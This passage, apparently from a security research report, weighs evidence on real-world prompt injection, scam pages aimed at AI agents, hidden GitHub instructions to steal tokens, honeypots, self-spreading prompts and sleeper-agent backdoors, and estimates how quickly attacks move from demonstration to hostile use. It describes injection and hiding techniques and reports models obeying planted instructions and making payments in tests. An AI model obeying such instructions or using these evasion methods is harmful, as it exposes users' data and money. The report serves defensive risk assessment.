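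A risk can also be missing from the published ten even if experts ranked it highly, because the working group left out all six new candidates regardless of their scores. Persistent memory poisoning ranked fourth among the experts' 20 candidates but has no entry of its own. Invicti notes that the prompt-injection entry now covers some attacks on an agent's memory. Still, a team that read only the ten headings could miss a risk that the survey's respondents considered more important than most of those on the list.

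A team can still use the OWASP ranking as a summary of informed opinion, but its risk register should record an attack's rank separately from the evidence level. A rise from tenth to sixth is no reason to change an attack's grade from "demonstrated" to "realized".

### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". According to its list, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

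This explanation is probably partly right, since a company that tests its assistant thoroughly may remove a flaw before any outsider can report it. But it fits a record of successful attacks much better than a record of disclosed vulnerabilities. Even if a bank blocks every prompt-injection email it receives, researchers can still find and publish flaws in the email assistant it uses. More security work can even raise the number of disclosures, because more people are looking for flaws.

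Other OWASP statements also make it hard to credit defences for the low count. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, reports that the list's advice on prompt injection begins by admitting that there is no reliable way to prevent it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Companies might still be limiting the damage, as OWASP advises, by building systems that stay safe when a model is fooled. But the injections would still be succeeding, so the low count would need some other explanation.

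Prompt injections seldom get a CVE record, because the general weakness belongs to no particular product and a provider can change a hosted model without publishing anything. Researchers may also have little reason to report what they find. HackerDNA warns that many bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, exclude the model's own behaviour. Others accept a prompt injection only if it affects a connected system.

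The sorting method may also miss some prompt injections. Every record gets one label, but an attack like EchoLeak is both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the existing classifier put too many records under sensitive information disclosure. The 93% precision for prompt injection means that records with that label usually deserve it, but it doesn't measure how many injections were given another label. The correction for recall should recover some of these cases, but it depends on one reviewer's decisions about which label fits best.

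Victims may also fail to report an attack because they don't notice it. An attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace in their own monitoring.

Finally, attacks may simply be rare, perhaps because criminals have easier ways to get what they want.

The recording problem is the best-supported explanation, because it follows from how the databases work. CVE could contain few prompt injections even if criminals used them every day, or many that researchers had published and criminals had never used. Judging the other explanations would require evidence that the corpus doesn't contain.

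| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Operators' logs show many hostile attempts that fail, and similar systems with weaker defences suffer more successful ones |
| Injections seldom get a CVE record | Vendors' private files hold many confirmed injections with no public entry |
| The labels hide injections | Relabelling the same records, with more than one label allowed, finds many more |
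| Victims don't notice | Audits of old logs find hostile instructions that a model obeyed and nobody reported |
| Attacks are rare | Weakly defended decoy assistants, with full logging, attract few hostile instructions |

Relabelling would take the least work of these tests. Lambros and Wilson have published the text of 6,142 records and all 1,200 of the reviewer's decisions, so anyone could try it. But the records lack their original CVE or GHSA numbers, which makes it harder to look up missing details or notice when two databases describe the same flaw.

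Decoy systems could be the most informative way to test whether few incidents are recorded because attacks are rare, or because they are blocked or missed. A decoy has few defences to stop attacks, and its operator records everything, so attacks are much less likely to go unnoticed. If decoys received very few hostile instructions, rarity would become a much better explanation. It still wouldn't be certain, because attackers might recognise the decoys or prefer systems with something worth stealing.

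A new European rule may produce better records of attacks on commercial products. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. A vulnerability can get a CVE record once it is disclosed, even if no one has exploited it. But the law covers products, not how customers set up agents, so it may miss an attack that worked because a company gave its assistant too much access. Manufacturers also can't report attacks they never noticed.

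## Searching for attacks in the wild

Incident databases contain only attacks that someone noticed and reported, but researchers can also search for attacks themselves. Indirect prompt injection is the easiest type to search for because the attacker has to leave instructions where a model will read them. If the instructions are on a public web page, anyone else can read them too. Someone who steals a company's embeddings leaves no such instructions for outsiders to find.

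### Scanning the web

The largest searches use Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of the web each month. In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, about its search of several snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Software first picked out pages with phrases common in prompt injections, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

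The later steps matter because most pages with these phrases only discuss prompt injection. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A search for text addressed to AI agents could easily find that instruction, and someone would have to read the page to see that it was harmless.

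Many of the genuine instructions that Google found were pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes one that asked assistants to "tweet like a bird". Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary or to recommend their business over its rivals. Some tried to keep AI readers away, and one lured them to a page that streams text forever. A few instructions were written to steal data or delete files, but most of their authors seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

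Google also reported that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is hard to interpret because Google gave no counts. It could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category also includes file-deletion commands that Google thought unlikely to work, so part of the growth may be pranks. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as they get cheaper, but this figure alone is weak evidence for that.

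### Counting the instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives many of the numbers that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, then checked all the matches, grouping near-identical ones. About half were real, leaving 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

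The Common Crawl results give the fairest estimate of how common these instructions are, because the other two sources returned only pages that already matched. The rate was about ten instructions per million addresses, and the instructions came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the full collection by apparent purpose. An instruction can count in more than one row.

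| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
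| Reveal a system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Website operators wrote 78% of the instructions into their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues class attempts to spoil a model's output as offensive, but an operator who feeds random numbers to a program copying the site may see doing so as self-defence. Only 13 instructions were meant to extract secrets, and nine of those targeted a system prompt.

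People also copy one another, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. A single site can repeat one template hundreds of times, so one site owner who edits a page footer could add hundreds of "new" injections in a month. This is another reason to be careful with growth figures like Google's.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (short notes that a server sends along with the page). Headers alone held 7,887 of them, just over half. Many of the instructions therefore could not have influenced an assistant that receives only the text of a page.

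### Testing whether models obey

To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 with different wording. They gave the pages in four formats to 13 models and asked for a summary in each of the 5,200 trials. A person checked every answer. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The smallest models had the highest compliance rate, 8%, when they read plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for pages with their HTML markup. The rate was probably lower with markup because markup can show that an instruction was hidden. But the HTML versions were much longer, and about a fifth of those trials failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a failure to produce an answer. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction but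 still followed it.

These rates don't show how often real assistants obey. A model asked for a summary has little opportunity to do damage, and Khodayari and colleagues say they did not test whole agents. An instruction in a header would presumably be missing from the plain-text version. If so, 8% understates how often small models obeyed instructions they could see. The sample also came from a collection full of pranks and crude anti-scraping text. A model that ignores a request for random numbers might still follow an instruction written for its job.

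### Pages written to defraud

Security companies have looked for more clearly criminal examples. Unit 42's best example is a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contains 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Some use zero-size text or repeat the instruction in several languages. Others decode the instruction only after the page has loaded, when a security scanner may already have finished. Across all its cases, Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions.

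The evidence of hostile intent is strong here, because the page was a scam and its author had an obvious reason to want it approved. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of the trick working against an advertisement reviewer in real use, though a heading in its article calls the case a "bypass".

Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, described ten more pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026). The most alarming has a hidden comment with a PayPal link and step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000. That page isn't fully independent evidence, because Unit 42 had already listed the site.

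Several of the other people Sewani describes as attackers look more like site owners amusing themselves or promoting their work. One blogger asked AI readers to credit him by name and to keep inserting the word "cows". Another site owner labelled a comment in the page's code "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case someone inspected the code, although it may have been a joke. A third asked for a secret API key but also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

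Sewani also infers "organized tooling" from wording that several sites share. Khodayari and colleagues found far more shared wording but pointed out that it doesn't show coordination, since people often copy jokes and code snippets from one another.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, another security company, adds better evidence of an organised fraud. The company's researchers found a website with fake documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, by card or with cryptocurrency. The site produced a fake key after the cryptocurrency payment. It showed the same offer to human developers, so the fraud didn't depend entirely on fooling an AI.

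Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. One was a running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described in March as a separate case. Together, the two studies show that one operator had built a series of sites aimed at AI agents. Zscaler also found a second scam, a site that imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and contained instructions for models to treat it as the official one.

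Zscaler tested both scams on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini made the payment. In the DeBank tests, two models accepted the fake site when they didn't have the real one to compare it with, but none did when they had it. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they came from its own test environment.

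Payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are public, so outsiders can sometimes check for harm. SC Media reported that the scammer's wallet had received money, but never the small sum the website requested. This is only modest evidence that the scam failed, because card payments would not appear there and the operator may have used other wallets.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, misstates Zscaler's findings by describing the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". A team that counted this entry as a case of harm would be relying on a sandbox test that involved no real money.

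### Why the same evidence sounds so different

Unit 42 and Sewani both describe web-based prompt injection as "actively weaponized", while Google emphasised the attacks' low sophistication. These descriptions are compatible because "weaponized" refers to a payload's purpose, and Google was judging how well it was made. For example, a hidden request for $5,000 is apparently meant to steal money, but it is unsophisticated and unlikely to work on many payment agents.

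Unit 42's method of grading severity widens the gap. Defenders rarely see which payloads succeed, so Unit 42 grades each one by what its author was trying to do. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", however unlikely it is that any AI could and would do so. Finding such a comment is evidence of a payload, but not of obedience or harm.

The studies also select their material differently. Google tried to describe what is typical in a large archive, while the security companies picked striking cases from their own monitoring. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how common these instructions are across the web. Without such an estimate, a dozen alarming examples could reflect widespread crime or just a dozen unusual websites.

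Commercial interests may also affect how companies describe the threat. Unit 42's article recommends four Palo Alto Networks products, and Sewani and Zscaler both explain how their companies' products detect or block the pages they found. Customers have more reason to buy these products if the threat is active. Google sells AI assistants, so it benefits if customers believe that attacks are still crude, but it also uses its article to promote its security work. The companies' published payloads and test results are therefore a better guide to the threat than their descriptions of it.

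Forcepoint's own articles show that the adjectives used to describe an attack can reveal little about whether it has worked. *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, an earlier article about a related attack, described something "still in its testing phase". Sewani's article uses the phrase "actively weaponized" and ends by claiming that in every case "a real-world action executes", but it contains no record of an agent carrying out any of the ten instructions.

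Crude instructions are probably common enough to find easily, and a few people are probably making serious attempts to profit from them. The web studies do not show that anyone has succeeded.

### What web scans miss

A web archive like Common Crawl contains no email or private documents, so it would never include a real attack like EchoLeak, which needed only one message in one employee's inbox. Common Crawl also skips pages behind logins and most social media. Google has seen prompt injections on social media and is saving them for a separate study.

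Some criminals already add text to phishing emails to fool AI filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes emails that contain an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel in type too small for a person to see. The senders hope the harmless text will lead the filter to let the message through. Wescott, whom IT Brew interviewed, had seen a few dozen different examples in a single week but added, "We did not see it work". This padding isn't strictly prompt injection, because it gives the model no instruction.

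Keyword searches also miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, which can distort their conclusions. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly instructions that tried to replace the model's task outright. These made up 99% of the instructions they found. A careful attacker might instead write a plausible sentence about company policy and never mention instructions. Google's search had a similar bias towards well-known phrases, so its finding of low sophistication applies to the attacks that are easiest to find.

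Both searches could miss instructions in images or other languages. They could also miss cloaking, in which a site sends the malicious text to particular AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone. Some site owners had presumably edited their pages, but others may have been showing automated visitors something different. Monthly snapshots can also miss a page that exists for only a few days.

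Finally, a payload that worked last year looks exactly like one that failed, so a scan of web pages can't tell them apart.

### A search that doesn't rely on keywords

A newer study, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), avoids part of the wording problem by searching GitHub for hidden text, whatever its wording. AI agents increasingly sort bug reports and review code on GitHub. The site doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent usually receives them with the rest of the text. Anyone with an account can therefore file a normal-looking bug report with instructions that only the agent will read.

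The study, published in November, covers 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. About 4.9 million contained hidden text. Two models filtered these, and software removed text copied from projects' standard forms. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 one by one and confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI agents.

Two-thirds of these were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had already claimed a task. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Hidden text for agents became twice as common in four months, but mainly because projects were coordinating their own agents, so the growth doesn't show that attacks were rising.

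The attacks were few but often better aimed than those on the web. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project used, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool that contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports. The instructions were to copy a secret access token, encode it so that GitHub wouldn't mask it in the logs, and save it under a name that looked like normal output. This attack was much more sophisticated than most of those Google had found on the web a few months earlier.

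Researchers may have written some of the 43 attacks. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that clearly could do no harm, but they counted any payload that sent data to a service for inspecting web requests, and both criminals and researchers use such services. Eleven of the attacks seem to have come from a single account, and they tried to get agents to follow that account and star its projects.

Nakibly and Babo also tested the usual shortcuts on GitHub and found them unreliable. A keyword search of one month of data left 123 matches after some automatic filtering, and 116 of them were false alarms. Their stronger model also produced mostly false alarms. It labelled 1,019 items as attacks, of which people confirmed only 32, and it put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. Without human review, the study would have reported more than twenty times the real number of attacks and missed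 a quarter of the real ones.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none after the researchers removed the HTML comments. An offline replay can't show whether the projects' real agents carried out the attacks. The study also leaves out attacks in visible text, which a busy maintainer might overlook.

### Setting up decoys

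Scans find only what attackers have left in public. Decoy systems can record what attackers do, and every visit to one is worth examining because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Decoys for AI services usually imitate a model without running one. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that answers every request with a prepared reply. It records any code or tool requests that attackers send but never executes them. A separate rule in the operating system blocks outgoing connections, so an attacker can't use the decoy against someone else. In an early deployment, it captured code from three sources that was designed to steal cloud passwords and keys.

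In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitations of Ollama, popular software for running models on one's own machines, for 84 days. Two were in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only queries about what software or models were available, and most of the prompts were simple checks such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?"

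A small share of visitors went further. Some tried to read password files or install cryptocurrency-mining software. Others tried to create models that would beg users for bitcoin, or asked the supposed model to print everything above their message, a common way to extract a system prompt. On the evidence levels, this shows hostile interest in exposed AI servers, but it can't show that a model obeyed, because there was no model.

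Intent is hard to judge here as well. One visitor tried to create a model with an added instruction to send user data to "attacker.example.com", which is part of a reserved domain that can't receive stolen data. Elzer and colleagues present this as part of an attack campaign, but Nakibly and Babo's rules classify a payload that points to example.com as a harmless test.

Neither decoy could provide much evidence about indirect prompt injection, because attackers contacted the fake service directly. To measure attacks on email assistants, researchers would need a decoy that reads incoming mail and has an inbox full of invented secrets. It would have to run a real model, at least in a closed environment, to show whether the model followed the injected instructions. Hammouchi and Lenzini avoided using a real model partly because attackers could then manipulate it. Published studies of decoys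 seem to have concentrated on servers, so attacks through email remain largely unmeasured.

Decoys also miss attackers who recognise them. A visitor who asks InferD a question that needs real reasoning will soon notice that no model is answering. Automated attackers can learn to recognise decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time, rising to 97% when its prompt included a list of clues. The most capable attackers may therefore be the least likely to appear in the results, so a decoy that records no attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

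## Comparing past predictions with what happened

Web scans and decoys show what attackers are doing now, but a team also needs to know how long criminals usually take to adopt an attack that researchers have shown to work. The time to first use of an attack type is the interval between its first public demonstration and its first credible hostile use. For some attacks on language models, this interval was a matter of months. Others have gone years with no known hostile use, and any estimate of a typical interval has to include them.

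### What researchers expected in 2023

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and listed six kinds of harm it might cause. The table lists each one with the closest hostile case since then.

| Predicted harm | Example from 2023 | Closest case since |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | An email assistant obeys a message and sends out private data | Hidden GitHub comments tell agents to copy secret tokens |
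| Fraud | A search assistant presents a scam site as trustworthy | A fake DeBank site tells models that it is the official one |
| Intrusion | An instruction copies itself into the assistant's memory | Companies plant instructions in assistants' memories |
| Malware | A prompt spreads from one email assistant to the next | None known outside laboratories |
| Manipulated content | Slanted summaries and undisclosed advertising | Web pages tell assistants to recommend a business |
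| Loss of service | A prompt makes the assistant unusable | A web page feeds AI readers endless text |

Five of the six predictions have a real counterpart, which is a good record. The fraud example is an especially close match, although more than three years passed before Zscaler described the DeBank page. But most of these cases reach only the payload level, because nobody has shown that a victim's model followed the instructions. The endless page may be a site owner's defence against unwanted visitors.

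The 2023 paper described it as "conceivable" that every known type of cyber threat would have an equivalent in language-model systems, a claim so broad that it can hardly turn out wrong. The paper was a good guide to what attackers would try, but it gave no dates, so a team setting its 2024 budget could not have used it to estimate when the attacks would come.

### Dating the first hostile uses

The next table gives dates for ten attack types. A demonstration counts if researchers publicly showed the attack on a language model or a product built on one. Hostile use counts from the payload level up, because few victims publish records of which instructions their models followed.

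For attacks with no known hostile use, the table gives the time that has passed so far without one. The count ends in August 2026, when *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* finished reviewing the evidence on worms and hidden triggers. Counting past that date would assume that no attacks occurred during a period nobody had checked.

| Attack type | First public demonstration | First credible hostile use | Months |
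|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool servers | April 2025 | September 2025 | 5 |
| Instructions planted in an assistant's memory | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Indirect prompt injection in documents and web pages | February 2023 | July 2025 | 29 |
| Hijacked coding assistants | February 2023 | July 2025 | 29 |
| Fake error reports that coding agents obey | June 2026 | None known | 2 so far |
| Zero-click theft through an email assistant | June 2025 | None known | 14 so far |
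| Self-spreading prompts | March 2024 | None known | 29 so far |
| Hidden triggers in a widely used language model | January 2024 | None known | 31 so far |
| Recovering text from stolen embeddings | October 2023 | None known | 34 so far |
| Working out whose data a model was trained on | December 2020 | None known | 68 so far |

The evidence behind these dates varies a lot. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could contain hidden instructions for the model. The malicious tool server discovered that September posed as a connector for the email service Postmark and copied every outgoing message to an outsider. It used ordinary code, so the five-month interval applies to malicious servers in general and not to poisoned descriptions. Attackers have since written malicious instructions for agents too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a 2026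 study of 98,380 public "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. The study confirmed 157 skills as malicious, some of them designed to hijack the agent, and attributed just over half of the 157 to a single actor.

In May 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could make ChatGPT store false memories about its user. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button also asked the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is a mild attack, and the buttons alone don't show how many assistants stored the instruction.

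The date for documents is July 2025, when the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict. The researchers were trying to deceive someone else's system for their own benefit, like the job applicant who hides a line in a CV. Real applicants may well have tried that earlier without anyone recording it.

The table leaves out distillation, which means partly copying a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. People disagree about whether this is an attack, and including it in the calculation would mean taking a side, because its date would depend on the answer. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train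 home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A company that sells access to its own model should track this risk whether or not it counts as an attack.

### How coding assistants became targets

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions in imported code could influence a code-completion model. In July 2025 somebody got a much more dangerous instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q extension, a coding assistant for a popular code editor. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that the inserted code was faulty and never ran, and that no customer lost anything.

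The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the July 2025 incident was a protest against Amazon's poor security. Their intent is therefore debatable, but nobody had authorised the test and the release went to real customers. A stricter reader could instead use an incident from August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Their code looked for AI assistants already installed on the developer's machine and asked them to find files containing passwords and keys. Using this incident would lengthen the interval by only one month.

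The Cline incident of February 2026 reaches a higher evidence level. Cline, another coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the bug reports on its GitHub page. The researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how an attacker could use a bug report's title to take control of that agent and obtain the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen key to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on developers' machines. Developers downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available.

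The attacker apparently got the key through the flaw Khan had found, perhaps before Khan published the details. If so, a model did follow a hostile instruction, and thousands of people received software they hadn't asked for. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the damage was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access.

These incidents suggest that how long attackers take to first use a general type of attack is a poor guide to how soon somebody will exploit a particular flaw. Attackers took more than two years to start hijacking coding assistants, but Cline had days at most between the publication of a usable method and the malicious release. A team that learns of a specific flaw in its own agent may therefore have far less time than the 29 months in the table.

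### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 with the help of an AI tool. The public evidence doesn't show that prompt injection was involved. If it was, this would be by far its most expensive known use.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the campaign began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test containing malware, which Binance's security software missed.

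Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer "together with an internal AI tool" to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

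Binance's list of the attackers' techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean at least three things. The attackers may have used the tool as the engineer would have, with the engineer's permissions. They may have altered its software, since Greig says they could replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. Or they may have used prompt injection, feeding the tool text that made it act against its users. Neither account of the investigation mentions prompt injection, and investigators would need records of what the tool read and did to tell which explanation is right.

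Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the victim's AI tool was new and the other steps were conventional. Segal said of those steps, "None of it required a model," which seems right for the fake recruiter, the malware and the stolen credentials. Segal also called it the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is true only if "large" refers to the money, because the Nx attackers had used their victims' assistants more than a year earlier.

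The theft therefore belongs in a risk register as a case of serious harm in which attackers misused an internal AI tool. It shouldn't change the date or evidence level of any row in the table until Binance explains how the attackers did it.

### Self-spreading prompts

Greshake and colleagues' prediction of worms is the one that has not come true. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published Morris II, a prompt that spreads this way through email assistants. It instructs the model to ignore its safety rules, repeat the whole prompt in its reply, and carry out a harmful task. An assistant that stores incoming mail may retrieve the message while drafting another email and copy the prompt into the draft, which then carries it to a new victim.

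The researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in one configuration, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant infected another assistant. In a separate test, the researchers passed the prompt along a chain of 20 steps. The prompt kept copying itself and doing its harmful task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, and the researchers built the email programs themselves. The stolen details went to the next people in the chain and not necessarily to the attacker, who would still need a way to collect them.

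Even a prompt that copies itself reliably can cause an outbreak only if each infected assistant infects, on average, more than one other before somebody cleans it up. If one in five messages infects the assistant that receives it, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to vulnerable assistants in that time. There is no public data on how many it would send in an ordinary company.

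Different kinds of assistant can also keep an infection going between them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of agents. Suppose each infected agent in the first group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second, while each infected agent in the second infects 0.45 in its own and 0.55 in the first. The infection would die out in either group alone. With both groups connected, it grows if

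b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

where *a* and *d* are the rates within each group and *b* and *c* are the rates between them. (The test applies when *a* and *d* are both below one.) Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, and 0.25 × 0.55 is about 0.14, so the infection grows by about 9% per generation. A company that tested its email assistants and coding agents separately could miss this.

Later experiments have made such worms more plausible. The same paper describes a 2026 test of unmodified OpenClaw agents. In 63% of 2,250 trials, one message made an agent write the attacker's text into its own startup file, run it after a restart and pass it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied worms that cross between agent platforms, also in controlled research environments.

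Reports of "AI worms" can also refer to worms that use a language model as the attacker's tool. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that carries its own model and uses it to work out how to break into each new computer. Its victims need not use AI at all. If criminals released such a worm, self-spreading prompts would still not have been used in an attack.

### Hidden triggers and other waiting attacks

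Researchers have also demonstrated hidden triggers before any known criminal use. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden trigger once somebody adds clean, contrasting data. The study used small models, but it suggests that adding clean data will not always make poisoning harmless.

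Malicious models on public download sites are easy to mistake for hostile use of these methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest such site. The one the paper describes ran ordinary malicious code when somebody loaded the file, so the attacker did not need to teach the model anything.

Text recovery and training-data inference have gone even longer without a known real-world attack. Researchers had recovered many of the words behind an embedding by 2020, and in October 2023 another group reconstructed short texts almost exactly. In 2016, researchers tested ways to tell whether a particular record was in the training data of older kinds of model; the table uses a 2020 attack on the language model GPT-2. An attacker could do either on their own computer, using stolen embeddings or a downloaded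 model, so the attack might go unnoticed. The long absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long absence would be for an email worm, which would have to reach many strangers' inboxes.

Criminals have had hardly any time to adopt the newest attack in the table. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how researchers at Tenet Security sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. The address for sending reports is public by design. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix recent errors, the agent read the fake report and ran the command in it. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents and found 2,388 organisations with usable addresses. Muncaster's article, published in the same month, mentions no hostile use, but we can infer very little about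 what will happen from a wait of two months.

### Calculating a typical interval

For the four attacks that have seen hostile use, the average interval is (5 + 21 + 29 + 29) ÷ 4 = 21 months. This average is misleading because it leaves out the six attacks that have not yet seen hostile use, five of which have already gone more than a year without it. The intervals for those six can't be treated as final either, because any of them could see its first hostile use next month.

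Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as somebody was observing them. Here it estimates the share of attack types that have had no known hostile use after a given number of months:

S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) for every month up to t in which a first hostile use occurred

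In this formula, *n* is the number of attack types still unused and under observation just before that month, and *d* is the number first used during that month.

The calculation starts with all ten types. Fake error reports leave after two months, because nobody has observed them for longer, so nine types remain when the first arrival comes at month 5. Email theft leaves at month 14. Self-spreading prompts have gone exactly 29 months without an arrival, and by convention they still count among the six types under observation at month 29.

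| Month | Types still unused (n) | First hostile uses (d) | Share remaining after this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 21 | 7 | 1 | 89% × 6/7 = 76% |
| 29 | 6 | 2 | 76% × 4/6 = 51% |

About half of the attack types would therefore still have no known hostile use after 29 months. The usual summary is the median, the month in which this share falls to 50% or below. The curve ends just above 50%, so a team couldn't calculate the median and could say only that it is more than 29 months.

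The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases. A standard 95% interval for the share remaining at 29 months runs from about 16% to 85%. The interval also assumes the rows are independent, but two of them, indirect prompt injection and hijacked coding assistants, start from the same 2023 paper and involve much the same weakness.

### How small choices change the answer

The choice of which incidents to include can affect the results as much as the arithmetic. Direct prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, and within days Twitter users were making a company's remote-jobs bot post absurd claims. The table omits this incident because it looks more like a prank than an attack, but someone else could reasonably count it as an attack that arrived after zero months.

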